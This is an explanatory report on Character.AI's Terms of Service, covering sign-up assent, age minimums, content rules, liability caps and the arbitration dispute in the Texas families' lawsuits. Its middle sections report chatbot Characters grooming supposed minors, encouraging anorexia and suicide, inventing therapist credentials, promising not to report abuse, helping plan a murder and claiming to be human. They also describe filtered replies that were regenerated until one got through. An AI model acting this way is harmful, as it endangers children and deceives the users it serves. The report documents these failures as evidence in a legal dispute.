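# Character.AI's Terms of Service and Their 2024–2025 Revisions

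## The service, the contract and how users accept it

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people chat with invented or imitated personalities. The personalities' replies are written by a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Character Technologies, Inc., a Delaware corporation with offices in California, runs the service. Everyone who uses it enters into a contract with the company called the Terms of Service (the Terms). Under the Terms, users give up most of their right to go to court and accept a low limit on what the company could owe. Some users were children, and when two Texas families sued over harm to their children, the company invoked the Terms in response.

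### The company and its Characters

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies in 2021. Both had been engineers at Google, working on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a consumer-protection suit against the company and both founders, Google kept LaMDA from the public over safety concerns, and the two men left to build something similar faster. The complaint dates the opening of Character.AI to 16 September 2022. The mobile app followed on 23 May 2023. In August 2024 Google hired back the founders along with a fifth of their employees, according to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families.

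A Character is a chatbot persona that any user can make and share with others. It may be a figure from history or fiction, or it may serve a practical purpose, like the "Interviewer", which users can practice with before a real interview. The maker writes the Character's description, and the company's model then generates its lines. On the question of who is responsible for those lines, two Texas mothers who sued in December 2024 argued that the company alone programs and controls the Characters. One of them, A.F. (2025), later submitted that complaint and the company's reply to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F.* The reply is the best record of how people came to accept the Terms.

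*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a 2026 study of how young people use Character.AI, reports more than 10 million user-made Characters, and users can keep conversations going with any number of them. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a statistics website's figure of over 20 million monthly users. People mostly use the service for open-ended chat (free conversation with a Character), which the company withdrew from under-18s by 25 November 2025. A paid plan at $9.99 a month provides priority access and shorter waits, according to a complaint by the Pennsylvania Department of State.

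The service is being sold. On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep running while it reorganises or sells itself, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Accounts and chat histories go to the buyer, except those of under-18s. The sale still needs approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

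### Three documents that work together

Terms of service are a standard-form contract. The company writes the whole text, and the customer either accepts it unchanged or goes elsewhere. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of the contracts of generative-AI services, points out that consumer protection law relies on the terms to determine what quality a customer may expect, what the service is suitable for and who is liable.

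The Community Guidelines, one of two documents that accompany Character.AI's Terms, set detailed rules of conduct. Terms.Law (2026), which publishes automated reviews of online contracts, notes that the Terms incorporate the Guidelines, so a user who breaks a Guideline also breaks the contract. According to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of platform policies, the company reserves the right to permanently suspend offenders and report serious violations to law enforcement.

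The Privacy Policy is a separate document that describes what personal data the company collects, how it uses the data and who it shares them with. The data include chat messages and voice recordings, which the company may use to train its models. A message to a Character can therefore be both content that the user licenses to the company under the Terms and personal data under the Privacy Policy.

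The documents also change at different times. The Terms and the Privacy Policy were once both dated 27 August 2025. The Privacy Policy that ConductAtlas now lists is dated 1 July 2026, but the Terms still have the August 2025 date. Because the Guidelines are part of the contract, the company can change what users may do by rewriting them, without changing the date on the Terms.

### From a checkbox to a notice

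On 10 March 2025 Character Technologies asked a federal court in Marshall, Texas, to send the two mothers' claims to arbitration. To succeed, it had to show that their children had agreed to the Terms, so its lawyers described the sign-up process in detail, with screenshots and a supporting declaration from Andy Nahman. This account comes from one side in a lawsuit, but it is specific enough to check, and the company said that the complaint alleged no defect in the sign-up screens.

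A.F.'s son, J.F. in the court papers, opened his account on 1 July 2023, when he was 15 by his mother's account. Whether he used the app or the website, the steps were the same:

1. The sign-up screen displayed links to the Terms and the Privacy Policy, with the link to the Terms in blue.
2. Directly below was a checkbox, with a statement that the user understood and agreed to both.
3. The user had to tick the box before the account could open.

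The other child, B.R., opened her account on 19 August 2024 and was 11 when her mother sued less than four months later. By the time she signed up, the company was using a different screen. It showed a notice, directly above or below a button marked "Join" or "Continue", that anyone who went on to create an account was agreeing to the Terms, which were linked in blue or bold type. Clicking the button both opened the account and accepted the contract. The company did not describe a checkbox on this screen.

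A third way to accept the Terms requires no account. Every version since the public launch has stated that by accessing or using the service "you're agreeing to these Terms", and that people who do not agree should not use it. The company quoted this sentence to the Texas court but based its argument on the two sign-up screens, which were much stronger evidence of agreement.

The dates of first use were in doubt. According to the complaint, J.F. began in about April 2023 and B.R. used the service for almost two years, up to October 2024. The company answered that these dates did not match the accounts that the families' lawyers had identified or the launch of the app, but acknowledged that the children might have used the service before signing up or had other accounts. It added that the dates made no difference because the arbitration agreement covers disputes that "have arisen or may arise".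 On that reading, accepting the terms in July 2023 also commits a user to arbitrate a dispute over something that happened in May.

The company also learned little about who was clicking. B.R. gave no name, while J.F. gave a false one and used an Apple privacy feature to disguise his email address.

### What the law makes of a click

A contract needs assent from both sides, which people can express through actions as well as words. The company told the court that, for online agreements, Texas law requires reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and an action by the user that unambiguously expresses agreement. The user doesn't have to have read the terms, as long as a reasonable person would have noticed them and known what the click meant.

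Lawyers sort online agreements by how well they resolve those questions. A "clickwrap" agreement, in which the user ticks a box, resolves them best, and courts routinely enforce it. J.F. accepted the terms this way. B.R.'s agreement was a "sign-in wrap", a notice beside a button that the user would press anyway. Courts commonly enforce these too if the notice is easy to see and close to the button. In *Phillips v. Neutron Holdings* (2019), which the company cited, a Texas federal court held a user to an arbitration clause because of a bold link near the sign-up button. The National Law Review reported that a California court reached a similar result for the gaming platform Roblox, where the buttons read "Sign Up" and "Continue". The weakest kind is "browsewrap", which treats mere use of a site as agreement. Courts usually want some evidence that the user knew or should have known of the terms,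 since people can use a website without seeing them.

Between July 2023 and August 2024, the company moved from the strongest form of acceptance to a slightly weaker one. The motion gives no date for the change.

The most consequential term a user accepts this way is arbitration. A private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury, the decision binds both sides, and the grounds for challenging it in court are very narrow. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires American courts to enforce such agreements much as they enforce other contracts. The versions J.F. and B.R. accepted each had a note near the top warning of the arbitration clause. Disputes go to JAMS, a private arbitration firm, though a user may still sue in small-claims court or complain to a government agency.

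The same note announced a class action waiver. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. People who accept a waiver promise to bring their claims individually instead. This matters most when each loss is small, because a $50 claim is not worth a lawyer's time unless it can be combined with many others.

In Texas, and in California, whose law the company chose to govern the Terms, a minor's contract is generally *voidable* rather than void, which means it is valid until the minor cancels, or "disaffirms", it. Only the minor's side can do this, and the adult or company on the other side stays bound. The rule protects minors from bad contracts while still letting them make good ones. California's Family Code allows the minor to disaffirm before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards.

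Being 15 therefore does not by itself settle whether the contract binds a user. Someone has to disaffirm, or cancel, the contract, as the Texas mothers tried to do on their children's behalf, and the other side can contest whether the attempt succeeded. Courts have held that a minor may not keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its obligations. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook* (2015), a federal appeals court found that minors who went on using Facebook after suing it had shown an intention not to disaffirm. Another appeals court, in *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), treated youth as a defence against an existing contract, not as a reason that no contract was formed. Character.AI cited both cases in its motion, and a party's lawyers pick decisions that help their side. But the starting rule, that the contract stands until the minor cancels it, is ordinary contract law.

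### The known versions

The company cited five exhibits to the Nahman declaration (A to E) for its statements about "every version" of the Terms since launch. That implies five versions between September 2022 and March 2025. The motion links only two of them to dates, which are the days the two children signed up. A sixth version carries its own date.

| Version | Known to be in force | Start date |
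|---|---|---|
| Exhibit A | No date established | Not established |
| Exhibit B | No date established | Not established |
| Exhibit C | 1 July 2023 (J.F. signs up) | Not established |
| Exhibit D | No date established | Not established |
| Exhibit E | 19 August 2024 (B.R. signs up) | Not established |
| Terms of 27 August 2025 | 27 August 2025 to at least 21 October 2026 | 27 August 2025 |

If the company lettered the exhibits by date, as the positions of C and E suggest, then A and B predate July 2023, D falls between C and E, and E was still in force when the company filed its motion. This is a guess based on the lettering, and another version between March and August 2025 cannot be ruled out.

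The evidence for the last row is stronger. TechIssuesToday (2025) reported at the time that users received notice of the new text before it took effect and that some reacted with alarm. ConductAtlas captured the Terms on 21 October 2026, nine days after the bankruptcy filing, and had recorded no change to them since its captures began.

According to Terms.Law, the Terms allow the company to change the text at its own discretion, with 30 days' notice of material changes. Someone who signed up in July 2023 ticked a box to accept the text in Exhibit C. Unless the company asked that person to click again, any agreement to the August 2025 text rests on the notice and continued use, which is much closer to browsewrap than to ticking a box.

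## Age minimums, forbidden conduct and rights over content

### Who may sign up

The Terms bar anyone under 13 from signing up, and anyone under 16 who is a citizen or resident of the United Kingdom or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Terms.Law reproduces the full clause. The rule covers citizens living abroad, so a French 14-year-old in Texas may not join. The Privacy Policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, applies the under-16 rule only to residents, which would suggest that the same teenager may join.

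Both ages match privacy laws, though the clause gives no reason for either. Thirteen is the threshold in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 US law. If a service is aimed at children under 13, or knows that a user is under 13, it must notify the child's parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. A company that bans under-13s hopes to avoid these duties.

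Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, sets 16 as the default age at which children can consent on their own when an online service relies on consent to process their personal data. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise consent. Member states may lower the age as far as 13, and several have. The UK, which kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU, also chose 13, so UK consent law doesn't explain why a 14-year-old there can't join. The company probably applied the highest age throughout the region, which avoids tracking each country's limit. Hwb, the Welsh Government's website for schools, gives the minimum age as 16.

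Teenagers above the minimum age can apparently join without a parent's permission. ConductAtlas quotes the age clause and the sentence before it, which requires users to give accurate and complete information about themselves, and neither mentions parental permission. ConductAtlas has since withdrawn its quotations from the Terms because it could not find them in its captured copies, but Terms.Law prints the age clause in the same words. The only provisions for minors that Terms.Law lists are the age minimum and a ban on soliciting minors' personal information. In their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), the two Texas mothers, A.F. and A.R., stated that neither had entered into any agreement with the company over her child's use. A.F. relied instead on the app store's age rating, which was 12+ when her son downloaded the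 app, a year below the minimum in the Terms.

For most of the service's life, the age clause relied on users to report their age truthfully. A student study from Georgetown Law (2025) of whether platforms "willfully disregard" signs that a user is a minor examined self-declared age at sign-up, among other practices, at Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI. On 15 August 2024, a tester for the mothers' lawyers opened an account with the birth date 15 August 2011, which made the user 13 that day. The complaint argues that the industry knows such a date is probably false, and alleges that the company accepts an unrealistic number of users who turn 13 on the day they join. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that a false birth date still worked in 2026, after the company had introduced age assurance.

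A.R.'s daughter, B.R., was under 13 when she joined, so the company was invoking a contract against her that had barred her from signing up. The mothers accused the company of violating COPPA by collecting data from children under 13 without parental notice or consent.

### What users may not do

Futurism's *Kid-Friendly AI Platform Character.AI Is Hosting Pedophile Bots That Groom Users* (2024), an investigation by a technology news site, quotes the rules on sexual and abusive content from the Terms then in force. Terms.Law summarises the August 2025 text's rules on personal information, impersonation and advice. The rule on self-harm comes from the Community Guidelines, which ConductAtlas quotes.

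| Subject | What the rule forbids | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual exploitation of minors | Content that exploits or abuses a minor, including abuse imagery and grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse the child) | Terms |
| Obscene or abusive material | Obscene, pornographic or abusive content | Terms |
| Minors' personal information | Soliciting it | Terms |
| Real people | Taking a person's name, likeness or persona without permission, except for parody or commentary; deepfakes made with the voice features | Terms |
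| Health advice | Content that seeks to provide medical or mental-health advice | Terms |
| Self-harm, suicide and eating disorders | Promoting, glorifying or encouraging them, including through extreme fitness content and body shaming | Guidelines |

The Guideline on self-harm allows careful discussion of the subject. In October 2024, according to Futurism, the company announced that discussion of suicide violated its terms of service, a much stricter rule.

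The Guidelines, like the Terms, prohibit impersonation. They cover both public figures and private individuals, according to ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*. Yet Dupré's *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* reported that Characters based on Elon Musk and Selena Gomez were among the most popular on the site, and that the company appeared to have closed them to under-18s. Unless those people had consented or the Characters counted as parody, the company's rules already prohibited these Characters for users of any age.

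### Whom the rules bind

Each of these rules is a promise from the user to the company. This arrangement works well enough on a site where users write everything, but Lee and Joseph point out in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* that Character.AI merges user-generated content with generative AI.

According to the A.F. complaint, the creator of a Character supplies a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and a longer "definition", often made up of sample dialogue. The greeting is the only line in a chat that the creator wrote, and creators cannot read other people's conversations with their Characters.

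The impersonation rule fits this arrangement best because a maker breaks it by publishing a Character with someone else's name and face, regardless of what the model generates. The rule against grooming covers a maker whose profile advertises a sexual interest in children, and presumably a user who steers a chat that way. But no user has broken the rule if an innocuous profile and a child's innocent message produce a sexual reply.

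The ban on soliciting minors' personal information covers even less of what happens in ordinary chat, because people talk to Characters and not to each other. Someone who created a Character to extract a child's address could not read the child's answer, though the company could.

For Characters that give health advice, the maker typically writes the job title and the model generates the rest of the persona. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), in a complaint about therapy chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's services, noted that makers need no medical training and need not supply meaningful information to guide the replies. Some of the chatbots promised confidentiality, although the companies' terms let them use what people type. When the mothers' lawyers questioned a Character named "Psychotherapist" on 29 November 2024, the model invented a master's degree, a training internship and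 14 years of practice for it. The company had reason to expect people to use Characters this way. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer said in an August 2023 interview, quoted in the A.F. complaint, that users described a video game character as their new therapist.

How far can a maker control the replies? In June 2024 a tester for the A.F. complaint made three Characters and gave each one a prohibition:

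- One was never to kiss anyone or be sexual. After a few exchanges the model wrote a kiss.
- One was never to tell stories. It produced a story at the first request.
- One was never to swear. It listed swear words when asked, and in a new chat it held back at first and then supplied some.

The complaint presents these results as proof that the company alone controls the Characters. A handful of chats with three Characters can't establish how often instructions fail, and the hesitation in the last test suggests that the instructions have some effect. The tests do show that a maker can write a harmless Character in good faith and still be unable to guarantee harmless replies.

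In one sense, Character.AI applies its content rules to its own model. The Guidelines, as ConductAtlas quotes them, describe classifiers (programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable) that filter the model's replies, with stricter ones for users under 18. This description is not a promise that the filters will work. According to Terms.Law, the Terms warn that AI-generated chats are unpredictable and may be offensive, and they place all the risk on the user.

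### Who owns the result

As between users and the company, users own the Characters they create and the text they generate with the service. They also give the company a worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable licence to all of it. For messages, images and other material that users submit, the licence covers any purpose related to Character.AI, including commercial ones. For Characters and generated text, it covers any purpose, and other users may chat with a Character and remix content. The licence is nonexclusive, so a maker may take the same Character elsewhere, but can't withdraw it from the company. The A.F. complaint quotes the licence for submitted content from the December 2024 Terms in much the same words, so this clause predates the August 2025 revision. Closing an account doesn't end the licence, and Terms.Law adds that the Privacy Policy lets the company keep popular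 public Characters running after their makers leave. The licence is transferable, so the company can pass it to whoever buys the platform. Ownership may therefore give users little control, especially as US copyright protection for purely AI-generated text is uncertain.

The company may close an account for any reason, at its sole discretion and without notice. Terms.Law lists inactivity and perceived violations of the "spirit" of the Terms as possible grounds. The company may delete the account's files immediately, and it disclaims liability for doing so. By comparison, OpenAI's terms list the grounds for termination and offer an appeal. Character.AI's Terms acknowledge that users may be able to sue, where local law allows, if the company closes their account in breach of the contract, but closing an account will seldom be a breach, since the company may do so for any reason. A chat that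 violates the Guidelines triggers a milder penalty, an automatic 24-hour suspension, according to ConductAtlas.

### The rules in practice

In an investigation published on 13 November 2024, Futurism's reporters chose Characters whose public profiles looked alarming and chatted with them through a decoy account, telling one that the user was 15 and another that she was 16. One profile openly described a sexual interest in children, and that Character had held more than 1,400 conversations. The replies flattered the supposed child, urged her to keep the chats secret and became sexual. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a Purdue University professor who studies online child sex offenders, read the logs and identified the behaviour as grooming. The service's filter sometimes cut off a reply with a warning, but it then invited the user to generate another, and the reporters could repeat this until one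 got through.

The company replied through a crisis PR firm. It said it had removed the Characters, whose maker had "grossly violated our policies", and conceded that its moderation should have caught some of the wording. It added that users create hundreds of thousands of Characters every day, and that it screens them with lists of blocked words and acts on reports. Futurism then found that one of the Characters it had flagged was still online, and a simple search turned up more profiles of the same kind. The company removed that Character after a second enquiry and promised to review the others.

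The reporters searched for the worst profiles, so their findings can't show how often a teenager would come across such a Character by chance. The findings are still good evidence about enforcement, because the profiles broke the rules in plain words that a basic text filter could have found. In its statement, the company blamed the profiles' maker, which was fair for the profiles themselves, but it did not address the replies, which its own model had written.

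On 25 November 2024, Futurism published a second investigation, this one about eating disorders. According to the A.F. complaint, which attached the article, anyone could use a simple keyword search to find Characters that encouraged anorexia. One called itself a weight-loss coach and used a disguised spelling of a slang term for the illness. The replies recommended dangerously low-calorie diets and excessive exercise, and criticised users whose weight was healthy. A month earlier, Futurism had reported on Characters devoted to suicide, one of which had logged over a million conversations. The service's suicide-prevention pop-up rarely appeared in chats with these Characters, and testers could ignore it and carry on.

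The A.F. complaint devotes a section to the argument that the chatbots consistently fail to follow the company's own Terms, and it draws on tests by the mothers' lawyers as well as on Futurism's work. These are allegations by one side. Law360 lists the case with its report that the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over harm to underage users, so a trial never examined the tests. Their designs differed a good deal:

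- **A child's account.** The account that the tester opened on 15 August 2024, with a stated age of 13, chatted for just under an hour with Characters that the service itself recommended. The lawyers recorded the screen. One chat became a sexual role-play in which the tester wrote 80 words and the model 4,135. Filter warnings appeared, but the abuse continued.
- **Questions about sex and drugs.** A tester who claimed to be 13 put these to several Characters. One reply noted that the user was too young for explicit detail and then gave some, until the filter stopped it. A Character for brainstorming suggested places to hide drugs at school.
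- **A confession to a therapist.** On 29 November 2024 a tester posed as an adult who was sexually abusing a teenage relative. The "Psychotherapist" Character assured him that it would not report him.
- **A murder plan.** A tester posing as a high-school student told a Character named "Serial Killer" that he wanted to kill a rival. Over about an hour the model helped him plan the killing and avoid arrest. It also told him to disregard the company's notice that Characters are not real people.

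The murder test is the most lurid but the weakest evidence of ordinary use, because the tester chose a Character with that name and announced his aim. The August test is harder to dismiss, because the service chose the Characters, the account listed a child's age, and the model wrote 98 per cent of the words. The drugs question matters most for the Terms. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the maker of a brainstorming aid had done anything wrong, so the company could not have fixed the problem by removing a rule-breaking user.

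In a larger test in 2025, parents' groups chatted for 50 hours through accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17. They counted 669 sexual, manipulative, violent or racist interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*. The newspaper reported that the chatbots claimed to be human in 173 of them, but the groups' own report (ParentsTogether Action, 2025) gives 173 as the total for all kinds of emotional manipulation and addiction, including demands for more of the child's time. Futurism reported that the company said such testing "does not mirror typical user behavior" but accepted a responsibility to make the platform safer. The objection is reasonable as a criticism of the rate, since testers looking for harmful replies will find more of them than most teenagers do, but it doesn't explain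 why accounts with a child's stated age could get such replies at all.

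## Liability limits and compulsory arbitration

Several clauses in the Terms aim to stop users harmed by replies like these from recovering money from the company, or to keep the sum very small. Others keep the dispute out of court. Terms.Law quotes or summarises these clauses from the August 2025 text.

### What the company agrees to owe

The company provides the service "AS IS" and disclaims all warranties, which are promises about quality. The law adds some of these promises to a sale even when the seller is silent, such as the promise that a product is fit for ordinary use. Without warranties, a user can't sue over a broken promise that the Characters would be accurate or suitable for teenagers. The disclaimer protects the company less against tort claims, which concern wrongful injury and don't depend on a promise. A.F. and A.R. relied mainly on tort claims, such as negligence and strict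 liability for a defective product.

Under the release in Character.AI's terms, users give up claims against the company for "any and all losses" arising from their use of the service. Californians also waive section 1542 of the state's Civil Code, which normally stops people from releasing claims they don't yet know about. That waiver is common in settlements, where the harm has already happened and both sides have lawyers, but Character.AI's users accept it before their first conversation.

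The same clause requires users to indemnify the company, or cover its losses. If a user made a Character that defamed a neighbour, and the neighbour sued the company, the company could require the user to pay its losses. Courts usually read indemnities as covering claims by outsiders, such as the neighbour, though the wording could also be read to make a user who sues the company pay its costs.

For any claim that survives the release, the company's liability is capped at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. At $9.99 a month, a subscriber would have to pay for eleven months to raise the cap above $100, assuming every payment counts. According to ConductAtlas, the clause also excludes indirect and consequential damages (knock-on losses) and exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer.

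Users must file any claim within one year, whereas the law often allows two to four years for consumer claims. Terms.Law found no shortened deadline in OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. People in the European Economic Area are exempt from the one-year limit, and the company remains liable to them for gross negligence and for breaches of its central obligations.

The company needs the cap in case a court or arbitrator rejects the release, because an enforceable release would leave no liability to limit.

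### A serious injury on a free account

Suppose an adult in California, who has never paid for the service, follows a Character's encouragement to self-harm and ends up in hospital. Medical bills and lost wages come to $60,000. The user's recovery would depend on which clauses held:

| Clauses that hold | When the user files | Most the user could recover |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Within a year | Nothing, because the release covers the claim |
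| All except the release | Within a year | $100 |
| All except the release | After 13 months | Nothing |
| Only the one-year limit | Within a year | $60,000, plus damages for pain and suffering |

The last row assumes that the user can prove the company's responsibility, which would be the hardest part of the case.

Courts would be unlikely to enforce every clause when the injury is this serious. California law governs the Terms, and section 1668 of its Civil Code voids contracts that excuse a party from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's supreme court held that the section also forbids caps on damages for wilful injury. California courts refuse to enforce releases of gross negligence, and a seller generally can't use a contract to escape strict liability to a consumer injured by a defective product.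 The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, presumes that a limit on consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair. These last two rules apply only if a chatbot counts as a product or as goods, which is why A.F. argues in the complaint that Character.AI is a product.

California courts are most likely to enforce the release against a claim of ordinary negligence, since they regularly uphold such releases for gyms and sports. They may be even more likely to enforce the one-year limit, because they accept shortened deadlines that they consider reasonable.

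Minors have a much simpler way out, because disaffirming the contract frees them from the release, the cap, the deadline and the arbitration clause all at once. It therefore matters a great deal who decides whether a minor has disaffirmed, and the Terms give that decision to an arbitrator.

### How a dispute proceeds

A user can avoid arbitration by sending an email within 30 days of first agreeing to the Terms, so someone who joined in 2023 apparently got no new chance to opt out when the Terms changed in August 2025. The opt-out helps only people who know about it, and Doe (2025), the name under which A.F. answered senators' written questions, cited research by Roseanna Sommers for the claim that 99 per cent of American adults don't realise they have accepted arbitration clauses online. A parent who discovers a child's account after those 30 days is also too late to opt out.

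Sources disagree on the email address. Terms.Law gives arbitration@character.ai, while ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver* gives legal@character.ai. ConductAtlas later withdrew its clause listings for the Terms because the quoted wording appeared in none of its captures, according to its page on the *Character.AI Terms of Service*. The Terms.Law address therefore has better support, but the contract itself should settle the matter, and a cautious user could write to both.

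Anyone who hasn't opted out must begin by sending the company a Notice of Dispute by certified mail. The two sides then have 60 days to negotiate. If they fail, the user can take the claim to JAMS, which selects the arbitrator. The proceedings are confidential. The versions that J.F. and B.R. accepted use JAMS's Streamlined Rules, which JAMS designed mainly for smaller claims.

None of this is unusual for an online service. ConductAtlas found arbitration clauses at 113 of the 325 platforms it tracked, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have one.

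When 75 or more people bring similar claims, the Terms provide for a different procedure, a "bellwether" process in which a few test cases go first while the other claimants wait. The results help both sides estimate what the remaining claims may be worth. Companies typically pay most of the arbitrator's fees, so thousands of individual cases can be very expensive for them even if every claim is weak.

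That wait can make such a procedure unenforceable. On 27 August 2025, the date on Character.AI's current Terms, a federal appeals court ruled on a similar arrangement in *Pandolfi v. AviaGames*. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which had filed a brief supporting bellwether procedures, the court held the scheme unfair under California law because long delays would discourage consumers and the burden fell unequally. The court also upheld the trial judge's refusal to remove the unfair part and enforce the rest of the delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator rule on the arbitration agreement itself (Ninth Circuit, *Petition Appendix*, 2026). A company with a flawed procedure for mass claims can therefore lose its delegation clause as well. Whether Character.AI's version has the same flaw depends on how long later claimants must wait.

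Under the exceptions to arbitration, users can still file small claims in court and complain to government agencies. A person can seek up to $12,500 in small-claims court in California and up to $20,000 in Texas, though the company could still invoke the $100 cap there. Government agencies can seek relief on users' behalf, and a state such as Kentucky can sue in open court because it never agreed to the Terms.

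### The company's case against J.F. and B.R.

In their December 2024 complaint, the mothers tried to disaffirm "any and all" agreements their children had made with the company. The company replied with three arguments in its March 2025 motion, which A.F. attached to her testimony.

The company first argued that both children had agreed to the Terms on the sign-up screens. Their mothers hadn't, but the company said this made no difference because the children were the real parties to the case. A minor can't sue alone, so a parent sues on the child's behalf.

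The company next relied on the delegation clause, which reads "All issues are for the arbitrator to decide" and expressly includes whether the arbitration agreement is enforceable. If a child has cancelled the whole contract, however, that would seem to cancel the delegation clause too, leaving the arbitrator with no authority. The US Supreme Court avoids this problem by treating a delegation clause as a separate agreement. Under *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), a court must enforce the clause unless someone challenges it specifically. The mothers had challenged everything at once, so on the company's reading their objection had to go to the arbitrator.

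Earlier rulings strongly supported the company on this point. The appeals court in *K.F.C. v. Snap* had let the arbitrator decide whether being a minor was a defence against the contract, and another appeals court had ruled the same way in a case about the online marketplace StockX. The appeals court that covers Texas hadn't ruled on minors, but in *Primerica v. Brown* (2002) it had sent the similar defence of mental incapacity to arbitration.

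Later rulings on minors and arbitration differed. Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, in *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*, describe a December 2025 decision, *Williams v. Moon Active*, in which a minor's attempt to disaffirm "all contracts" went to the arbitrator. But on 30 September 2025, in *Bishop v. SZ DJI*, a judge in the same Texas district as A.F.'s case refused to order arbitration after finding that a boy had validly disaffirmed a drone app's terms. Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025), a law firm's digest of rulings, notes that only the son had downloaded the app, although his family had bought the drone. J.F. and B.R. were in much the same position, since neither mother had accepted the Terms.

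Finally, in case the court chose to decide the question itself, the company argued that the children couldn't disaffirm the contract because both had enjoyed its benefits by using the service and meant to continue. It compared them to the minors in *C.M.D. v. Facebook*, who had kept using Facebook after suing it.

This was the weakest part of the motion. The company had no evidence that J.F. had used Character.AI after the lawsuit began. It relied on a line in the complaint that he would return to Character.AI "the first chance he gets", but that showed only that he wanted to use it, and his mother had offered the line as evidence of harm. The evidence on B.R. was better because someone had accessed her account on 31 December 2024, three weeks after the complaint, though the motion doesn't identify who. The company also speculated that the children might have other accounts that it hadn't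 found.

The principle that a minor can't keep a contract's benefits and disaffirm it also fits these facts poorly. The Texas precedent that the company quoted, *Dairyland v. Roman* (1973), concerned an insurance policy, and a minor who claims on a policy wants something the contract provides. The mothers wanted compensation for conversations that they said had injured their children. The company replied that the principle applies even to an addicted child.

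B.R. was below the Terms' minimum age, which made the company's argument even more awkward because it was claiming that she had accepted the benefits of a service its own rules forbade her to use. Her age had little effect on who should decide, since the law on minors' contracts does not treat children under 13 differently from older minors.

Google and the two founders also asked for arbitration, as MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reported. They relied on the same clause, although it covers disputes "between you and Character.AI" and does not name Google or the founders.

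### Why the mothers agreed to arbitrate

The parents' reply called the arbitration clause "buried" and unenforceable against children, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). But the parents accepted that an arbitrator should decide whether the clause was enforceable, writing that the defendants' "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy left them "no practical choice".

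Federal law explains the complaint. If a judge refuses to order arbitration, the company can appeal immediately, and under *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) the case must stop until the appeal is over. The company's motion asked for that. If the judge orders arbitration and pauses the lawsuit, the other side generally can't appeal until much later. The mothers could therefore have won the argument against arbitration and still lost a year or more. Doe gave the same reason in her answers, saying that arbitration looked like the quicker way to settle the question.

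In April 2025, Magistrate Judge Roy Payne granted the requests to arbitrate. MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) describes a brief order that referred only to reasons he had given orally. Because the mothers had already agreed to let an arbitrator decide enforceability, the order is poor evidence of how the court would have ruled if the issue had been fully contested.

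A.F. told a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025 that the company had forced her family into arbitration under a contract that capped its liability at $100, and warned that the alternative was years of appeals. Once the family filed for arbitration, she said, the company "refused to participate". She said it had also compelled her son to give a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of his treatment team.

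In her more specific written answers after the hearing, Doe said that the company delayed paying the arbitrator's fees and questioned her son for no more than ten minutes. Taking a deposition is participating in some sense, so the phrase in her oral testimony probably refers to the unpaid fees or to an earlier stage. The written accusation is still serious because the company had insisted on arbitration and then, by her account, delayed it.

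The company denied offering A.F. $100 or asserting that its liability was limited to that sum, according to *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*, a September 2025 news report. The March motion is consistent with that denial, since it requests arbitration and never mentions the cap. But the cap was part of the contract the company wanted to enforce, and the motion did not waive the right to use it later.

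### What the arbitrator decided

Mealey's reported in *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025) that by 1 October 2025 one of the two families had won a partial arbitration award and asked to return to court. Later that month the magistrate judge lifted the stay (the pause on the lawsuit) for that family's child. Doe's account shows that the child was J.F.

The reports differ on the arbitrator's reason. Doe said the arbitrator decided that the clause "was not enforceable against my son". Mealey's reported in *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) that the claims fell outside the arbitration provision. Neither finding would bind another arbitrator, but a finding that a 15-year-old had validly cancelled the contract would help nearly every minor, while a finding about the wording would help only people with similar claims.

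The company lost the decision after winning the argument over who should make it. The dispute over arbitration still took up most of 2025. Doe said that her family returned to court, in a district known for moving quickly, at the point where it would have started if the company had never sought arbitration. She conceded that arbitration can be faster and cheaper than a lawsuit. Her main objections were that it is secret, that its decisions are final and that companies choose the arbitrator, though under these Terms JAMS makes the choice.

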